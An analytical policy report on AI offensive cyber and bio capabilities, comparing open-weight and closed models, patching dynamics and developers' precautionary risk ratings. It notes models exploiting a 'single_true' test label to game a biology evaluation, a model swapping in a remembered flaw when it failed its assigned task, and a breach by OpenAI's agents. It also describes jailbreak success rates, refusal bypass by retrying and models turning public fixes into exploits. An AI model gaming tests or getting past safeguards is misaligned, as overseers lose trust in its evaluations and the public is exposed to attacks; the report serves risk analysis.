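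Software has a finite number of flaws at any moment, but programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add 100 exploitable flaws a month to some body of software, and defenders remove 5% of the existing flaws each month. The total settles at 2,000, because 5% of 2,000 is 100. If AI raises the removal rate to 20%, the total falls to 500. But if AI also helps programmers write four times as much code each month with the same density of flaws, the total returns to 2,000.

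The optimists' argument therefore depends on catching flaws before release as well as clearing old ones. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make this possible eventually. The curl result is encouraging, since a new model found very little in a program that several AI scanners had already checked. But the flaws in PHP had survived for more than a decade, so a program's age and popularity don't guarantee that anyone has checked it well.

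The number of fixes doesn't show how far along this process is. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. A high monthly count could mean that developers are using up the supply of flaws or that the supply is larger than anyone thought. The kernel project also counts many minor bugs as vulnerabilities. A better sign of progress would be a steady fall in what each new model finds in code that an earlier model has searched.

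### Systems that nobody updates

Pessimists point to devices and programs that will never get a fix. If 10% of users never update, they are still exposed after a year, however quickly the others act. In the 30-day example, where everyone eventually updates, only 0.02% would still be exposed by then.

Horne criticized organizations for keeping old systems running after their makers have stopped supporting them. The NCSC's annual report says that even hackers linked to states often exploit flaws for which a patch already exists. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, according to Arghire. Each newly published flaw gives attackers another way into systems like these, so more discovery only harms their owners unless they can replace or disconnect the systems.

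The NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, though it says this isn't guaranteed. The expectation seems right for a company with a competent security team, but a small clinic with an unsupported server and nobody to replace it would benefit little from this advantage.

### Does first access decide it?

Supporters of staged access think the order in which people get a model matters more than the model's abilities. Defenders get it first and fix what they can before everyone else gets a similar model. Glasswing worked this way. OpenAI planned a similar rollout for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue.

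A head start helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for people to install fixes. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is roughly four months ahead of GPT-5.5 in exploitation, though the intervals are wide. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day of a 120-day head start and publishes a fix two weeks later, which is about the average time Anthropic reports for serious flaws. If half of the users who are still exposed install the fix every 30 days, about 9% remain exposed when the head start ends. If the report sits in a maintainer's queue and the fix comes out on day 90 instead, 50% remain exposed.

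So a backlog of unfixed flaws can use up most of the advantage, and whoever holds the list has to keep it secret. Staged access also mainly helps the organizations that get it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Their fixes help everyone who uses their software, but don't reach another organization's own neglected code.

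Developers also can't easily tell defensive requests from offensive ones, because a request to prove that a flaw is exploitable looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work at first. The National Academies think controlled access can give defenders more time but is unlikely to last. The extra time is still a decent reason to control access, as long as defenders use it to install fixes and not only to find more flaws.

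### Flaws in the mathematics

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the methods. This is a hard case because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in anyone's code, so defenders can't patch the algorithms and have to replace them everywhere.

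Unusually, the replacement existed before the discovery. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Writing the fix, one of the four abilities, is therefore largely done, but installing it is slow. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

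Only a small group of people know how usable the weaknesses are. The NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting classified systems, and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." The NCSC called the discovery new and valid and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses, several of which point to a common type of elliptic-curve encryption, but nobody has confirmed them. Soghoian also notes that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken when an attack needs less computing than it should, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

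The update formula applies here too, with years in place of days. If half of the remaining systems switch algorithms every two years and a hostile group finds a usable attack after one year, about 71% of systems would be exposed. If half switched every six months, 25% would be. These figures understate the risk to long-lived secrets, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them later, even if the system has since switched algorithms.

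Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too, although the companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses. The chance that others could make similar discoveries strengthens the case for warning people early. But rivals would also learn from the warning that there is something to find, and Soghoian worries that a rushed switch could take important systems down. Telling the government and withholding the methods looks like a reasonable compromise, since publishing them would have helped attackers years before most defenders could finish switching.

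### Which side should a flaw count for?

A comparison of offense and defense should classify a software flaw by what happens after its discovery. The flaw should count for defense only on systems where someone has removed it or blocked its use, and for offense on the remaining systems to the extent that a hostile group can exploit it.

Under this rule, the ten thousand flaws from Glasswing's first weeks are not yet a defensive gain, and the 75 open-source patches count as a gain only where users have installed them. A high score on ExploitBench is evidence for the offensive side. If a defender uses the same skill to get a flaw fixed, as Calif did with PHP, the number of repaired servers already includes the benefit, so counting the exploit too would count that benefit twice. The cryptographic weaknesses count for defense where post-quantum protection is already running, but elsewhere they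 are a potential gain for offense whose size outsiders can't yet estimate.

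## Which model sets the offensive baseline, closed or open-weight?

What a hostile group can do with AI depends on which model it can use. By August 2026, the best closed model had completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in seven of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model they had tested, completed it in one of ten. Anyone estimating the threat therefore has to decide which kind of model the attacker could use.

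There are four kinds of model to choose from:

| Kind of model | Example | Attackers who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, used inside a company | The models that found weaknesses in cryptography | States able to steal the weights, or an insider |
| Closed, for vetted users | Mythos Preview in April 2026 | The same, plus anyone who takes over an approved account |
| Closed, on public sale with safeguards | GPT-5.5 | People who can jailbreak it (get past its safeguards) or buy resold access |
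| Open-weight | Kimi K3 | Anyone who can pay for the computing |

Safeguards on public models probably don't keep out the most skilled attackers. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Size is also a practical barrier to using open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. To run it, most amateurs would have to rent computing power from a company that could in principle notice what they were doing. But models that fit on a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

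### AISI's comparison

In July 2026, AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. The same closed models were still the closest to each open-weight model when AISI used all 96 tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million.

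The lag was longer on cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through the first 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, then stalled about as far along as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it. Since Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the best models in hacking, DeepSeek's lag on this range was more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

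AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. But they resemble a whole attack more closely than the short tasks do, so the longer lag on the ranges deserves some weight.

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. It does seem to have narrowed since then, though the newer figure comes from just two models. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of those two, so it thinks its results slightly understate their abilities. Refusals made little difference, because DeepSeek V4 Pro declined tasks only occasionally and AISI got past this by retrying.

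The open-weight models were much cheaper than the closed ones. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 range attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The lower price helps with tasks DeepSeek can already do, but not with a long attack in which it keeps getting stuck at the same point.

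### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind the leading American models.

The lag is shorter if measured by the first complete attack. Mythos Preview completed the range in April, and Kimi K3 completed it just over three months later. For an attacker who can keep trying, the first success may matter more than the average. But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so nobody knows how many tries a success would typically take.

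Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models.

### Why do estimates of the lag differ?

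Even for a single model, the lag depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis and puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. The other estimates for the same model are longer:

| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
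| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The lag also depends on the date we count back from. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The six to seven months run from those releases to October. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, so it was about four to five months behind at release, which fits AISI's range. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

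*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, both at release and afterward. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after a closed model first reached its score. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

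Raschka's estimate of the lag is shorter than Epoch AI's mainly because it measures general ability and because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch AI's comparison. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, whereas Epoch AI's index includes Mythos Preview. Neither method can include models that companies keep private, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with such models, which would make the real lag longer.

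Public tests can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to well-known tests, or because the questions end up in the training data.

AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI give fairly similar estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, once all the lags are measured from release. Four to seven months is a reasonable summary, with the longer end more appropriate for long attacks.

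### What does the lag mean in ability?

If the time horizon doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag means the best closed model can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4/4.7)), and a seven-month lag means about 2.8 times as long. If the best closed model can do two-hour tasks 80% of the time, the best open-weight model can do tasks of 43 to 67 minutes equally reliably.

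The open-weight model would succeed on the two-hour tasks 59 to 69% of the time, assuming that k, which sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, is 1. Two independent tries at 59% give an 83% chance of at least one success. So where a failed try has no consequences for the attacker, one retry can make up for the whole lag.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
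|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times shorter | 1.8 times shorter |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times shorter | 2.8 times shorter |
| 2.9 months | 2.6 times shorter | 5.3 times shorter |

The lag can therefore shrink in months without the gap in ability shrinking. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the 2025 lag of six to ten months meant that open-weight models had a horizon 2.4 to 4.4 times shorter than closed models. If the doubling time has since fallen to 2.9 months, the gap is at least as large today, even though the lag is shorter.

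The formula also assumes steady progress. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By mid-October, six months after Mythos Preview appeared, no open-weight model had matched its score of 165 on Epoch AI's index.

### Has distillation narrowed the gap?

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could let a developer catch up without repeating all of the original research. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their suspicion isn't proof, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

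The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This is plausible because safeguards stop closed models from writing many exploits for the public, so a developer copying their answers would collect plenty of ordinary code but few attacks. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it was only 95 days behind in general ability at launch by Raschka's measure. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in overall ability, which doesn't fit.

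Distillation therefore plausibly contributed to the narrowing, but these results don't show how much. Separating its effect from other causes would require evidence about how the developers trained their models.

### Is there a similar lag in biology?

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its finding is evidence about safeguards rather than ability.

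Open-weight models hardly lag closed ones on tests of scientific knowledge. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. But these questions are close to saturation and don't test laboratory work. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices used models from mid-2025. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, is as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. The trial's null result therefore no longer applies even to open-weight models.

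### Which score fits which attacker?

Open-weight scores are the best guide to what an ordinary attacker can do now. Using them requires no assumptions about whether attackers can jailbreak or steal a closed model, and there is evidence that attackers used cheap open-weight models in autumn 2026. The scores also indicate a lasting risk, since the best available open-weight model can't become less capable.

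For a capable criminal group, though, the open-weight score is only a minimum, since the group may also have access to a closed model. How much access it gets depends on the closed model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but didn't work against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and resistance to simple techniques is weak evidence that safeguards would stop a skilled jailbreaker.

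Closed models' scores are more useful for planning ahead and for assessing state attackers. If the lag holds, open-weight models should be able to do in four to seven months what the best closed model can do today. A state may not have to wait, because it might steal a closed model's weights or get access through a developer in its own country. Even the best published score could understate what such an attacker can do, since companies' unreleased models may be stronger.

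### Is the lag a preparation period?

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues also describe the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders, which ended when models like GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. GLM-5.3 scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, but it can also build complete exploits by itself, the ability defenders had been preparing for.

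Only defenders who can use the closed model get the head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. A defender without special access may have to rely on the same open-weight models as the attackers. An attacker with a jailbreak or a stolen account can use the closed model without waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

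Defenders can also cut their head start short by publishing security fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But the lag offers much less protection once a fix is public, because the model doesn't have to discover the flaw itself.

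The July tests showed that open-weight models were still well behind closed ones at building exploits and completing long attacks. Some commentators think restricting closed models achieves little. One of them, Uren (2026), argued prematurely in a June 2026 Lawfare cybersecurity newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes a different objection. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he had seen little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have accelerated existing trends without causing a disaster. After the wave of serious flaws disclosed in October, he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it.

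His comparison can't show how much the delay helped. Project Glasswing's partners had found thousands of flaws between April and August, so there had already been some time to prepare when GLM-5.3 arrived. The quiet September could mean that the preparation worked or that the danger had been exaggerated from the start.

The preparation claim is therefore right mainly for defenders who have access and can install fixes quickly.

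The lag between closed and open-weight models could lengthen if open-weight developers waited longer before publishing weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, but two weeks is short compared with a lag of four to seven months. Measures against distillation would also lengthen the lag if distillation is an important reason it is short. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, though American rules would have limited influence over weights published in China.

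If someone stole a closed model's weights and leaked them, the lag would fall to zero. Better scaffolds and further training for open-weight models would shorten it more gradually.

Closed developers can change how long defenders have to prepare without affecting open-weight models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and an open-weight model matches it in August. If vetted defenders get the closed model in January, they have seven months to prepare, but if the company keeps it internal until April, they have four.

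## What does a precautionary high-risk designation show?

Developers of closed models rate the danger of their own models, and they can give a high rating as a precaution, before establishing that a model has a dangerous ability. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on a new model because of biological risk, though none had established that its model crossed the relevant threshold. People often cite high ratings as evidence of a dangerous ability, but OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is much stronger evidence than these precautionary cases, because the model had already built working exploits against well-protected software.

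### How capability thresholds work

Developers define their capability thresholds in words, not as test scores. These are the three companies' lower biology thresholds:

| Company | Threshold | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons |
| OpenAI | High | "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" |
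| Google DeepMind | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", which substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. None of these definitions puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningfully", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed the threshold. The companies also keep the details of their attack scenarios private to avoid helping attackers, which makes their judgments harder to check.

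The rules for acting on a threshold also differ between companies. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that a model needed stronger protections if it reached a threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may be getting close to a critical level. OpenAI can treat a model as High without being sure that it is.

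A company can therefore truthfully say it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability whenever its evidence of safety is too weak, even if it has run no tests. To say it found the ability, it needs evidence that the model has it.

### The 2025 designations

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which combine filters against weapons-related misuse with better security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, improved more modestly and didn't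 come near the ASL-3 threshold.

After releasing Sonnet 3.7, and before it had the results for Opus 4, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it hadn't determined that they were necessary, partly because it wanted practice in running them. It added that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 was below the threshold. The designation therefore reflects this plan as well as the test results, and Anthropic might have made it even if Opus 4 had scored somewhat lower.

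OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. The test results were unremarkable:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
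- On questions about errors in published protocols, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%.
- On ten hard questions that depended mainly on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* likewise concluded that the model performed much like o3. OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if no single one looked important. This is sensible, because a company that waited for a sudden jump might never act if progress were gradual. But it means the designation reflects doubts that had built up over several models rather than a striking new ability in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5* shows that the company used almost the same words in August to designate its next major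 model as High.

News coverage didn't always preserve the distinction. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented the precaution as a finding in its headline, though the article reported only that the model "might" raise the risk. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who couldn't say for sure that the model enabled novices, but still thought that releasing it without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible."

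Google DeepMind's designation was the most tentative. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge, in certain scenarios and at certain stages, to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the level itself, and added protections in the meantime. It also cautioned that its multiple-choice tests cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

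An alert of this kind can last a long time without the developer finding that a model has reached the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Deep Think reached it too, but solved only 3 of 13 hard hacking challenges, and the company judged it to be below the critical level. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

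### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's cyber ratings rose quickly. In July 2025, it rated ChatGPT agent below High. The model couldn't complete a simulated attack on a small online retailer, even with hints. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

On August 7, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, the next level up. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

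A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

The most important evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from tests against a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's security experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts then realized this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12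 hours. Astra took up to 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence because the model may have memorized old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. On OpenAI's version with newer flaws, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its attack.

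It is debatable whether this evidence satisfies the definition. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, though Irregular also reported zero-days in phones and cloud databases. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which counts against the rating. OpenAI hasn't named the products because some users may not have installed the fixes, so outsiders can't judge how well protected the products were.

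Even someone who thinks OpenAI interpreted "many" too broadly can accept that Astra broke into a current browser on its own. OpenAI based its finding on something the model did, and AISI's later tests on a hardened network support it. No comparable demonstration supports the precautionary biology ratings.

### Biology ratings in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

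In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities because it was broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" that way. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, released the same month, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident that any model crossed this threshold. Opus 5.5's rating therefore repeats an earlier precaution, and treating each new CB-1 rating as fresh evidence would count the same uncertainty several times.

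Anthropic judged that neither model reached CB-2. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.1 depended on weaknesses found in expert testing sessions. These sessions can reveal poor judgment that a question set would miss, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

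Some of these negative judgments were close. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, it judged that the model was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

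Anthropic also seems to have handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, it could not rule out CBRN-3, so it applied the protections for that level. In 2026, despite real doubts, it concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, though it added broader biology safeguards. "Did not cross CB-2" therefore means that Anthropic thought the model was probably below the threshold, not that it had ruled the ability out.

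### What a 10% rule tells an outsider

Suppose a developer designates a model as high-risk whenever it thinks the model has at least a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. An outsider who knows only this rule and the designation can tell that the developer's estimate was at least 10%, but not whether it was 11% or 95%.

A developer's first designation will often be near the bottom of that range. If its estimates for three successive models are 4%, 7% and 12%, it designates the third. If its estimates are accurate on average, about 88 out of 100 models designated at 12% won't have the ability. The developer can still be right to apply safeguards to all 100, because the harm from the other 12 could be enormous.

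How far a designation should change an outsider's mind depends on how often the developer designates models that lack the ability. Suppose the outsider initially gives a model a 20% chance of having it, and the developer designates 90% of the models that do. Bayes' rule gives the outsider's new estimate:

P(ability | designation) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

Here f is the share of models without the ability that the developer designates anyway.

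| f | Estimate after a designation | Estimate if the developer doesn't designate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 80% | 22% | 11% |

If a developer designates almost every model, a designation barely raises the estimate, from 20% to 22%. If the developer is moderately cautious (f = 30%), a designation roughly doubles the estimate, while a decision not to designate cuts it to about a sixth of its original value. A decision not to designate can therefore be more informative than a designation, provided that the developer tested the model properly. If the developer doesn't run such tests, the lack of a designation is no evidence that the model is safe.

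### What could bias the signal?

Protections are worth applying if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the model has the ability, H is the expected harm that the protections would prevent if it does, and C is what they cost. If H is $500 million and C is $50 million, a developer that weighs both should act when p exceeds 10%. If the cost falls to $10 million, it should act at 2%. So as safeguards get cheaper, a designation becomes weaker evidence of danger, even if the developer's caution hasn't changed.

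Some of these burdens appear to have eased. Fable 5's safeguards had often switched users to a weaker model when they asked harmless biology questions. Anthropic updated the safeguards in August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Google DeepMind's security already met the standard for CBRN Uplift Level 1 when it released Deep Think, so treating the model cautiously required less new work.

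The Critical rating was more disruptive for OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warned customers that the safeguards could interrupt even work unrelated to security. A company has less reason to exaggerate a danger when doing so delays its main product, which makes the rating more credible.

Marketing, however, could give developers a reason to designate a model high-risk, because a reputation for having a dangerously powerful model, or for caution, may attract customers and investors. The suspicion is reasonable, but the developers' documents neither confirm nor exclude it. Claiming to have strong protections can also cost less than having them. *ChatGPT Agent* notes that outsiders have essentially no way to disprove a claim that OpenAI has put its High security controls in place.

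Competition probably discourages designations on the whole, because customers who keep running into filters can switch to a rival. But designating a model becomes easier once a rival has done so. The three biology designations of 2025 came within about three months of each other, perhaps because the models had similar abilities or because the companies were watching one another. Either way, they aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

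Thresholds and tests also change. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no public definition of ASL-4, although the company had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's system card, the next major version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, put less emphasis on whether a model crosses a single threshold and more on overall risk.

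In Astra's system card, OpenAI said it was retiring two of its tests for Critical biological ability. In one, a model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell it how many correct answers there were, but some versions of the model worked out from the phrase "single_true" in a test environment label that there was only one.

OpenAI set provisional pass marks for the replacements, partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra missed all three. It also scored 0.528 on an older test that OpenAI had kept, below the pass mark of 0.600. With the same ability, it would have passed that test if OpenAI had set the mark at 0.5.

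### Did later evidence bear out the 2025 designations?

More than a year later, the evidence still doesn't settle whether the models crossed their thresholds. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no statistically significant benefit from mid-2025 models on its main measure, but it couldn't rule out that they doubled a novice's chance of success, which some people would call "significant" help.

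OpenAI had some warning of this result. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, it asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from other fields, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgment. The model also gave wrong details that could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The later analysis of the novices' conversations also found wrong advice.

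Anthropic hasn't treated its own precautionary designation as a finding of high risk either. In June 2026, it said, with some uncertainty, that the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. If that is right, Opus 4 probably didn't give such people a great deal of help in 2025.

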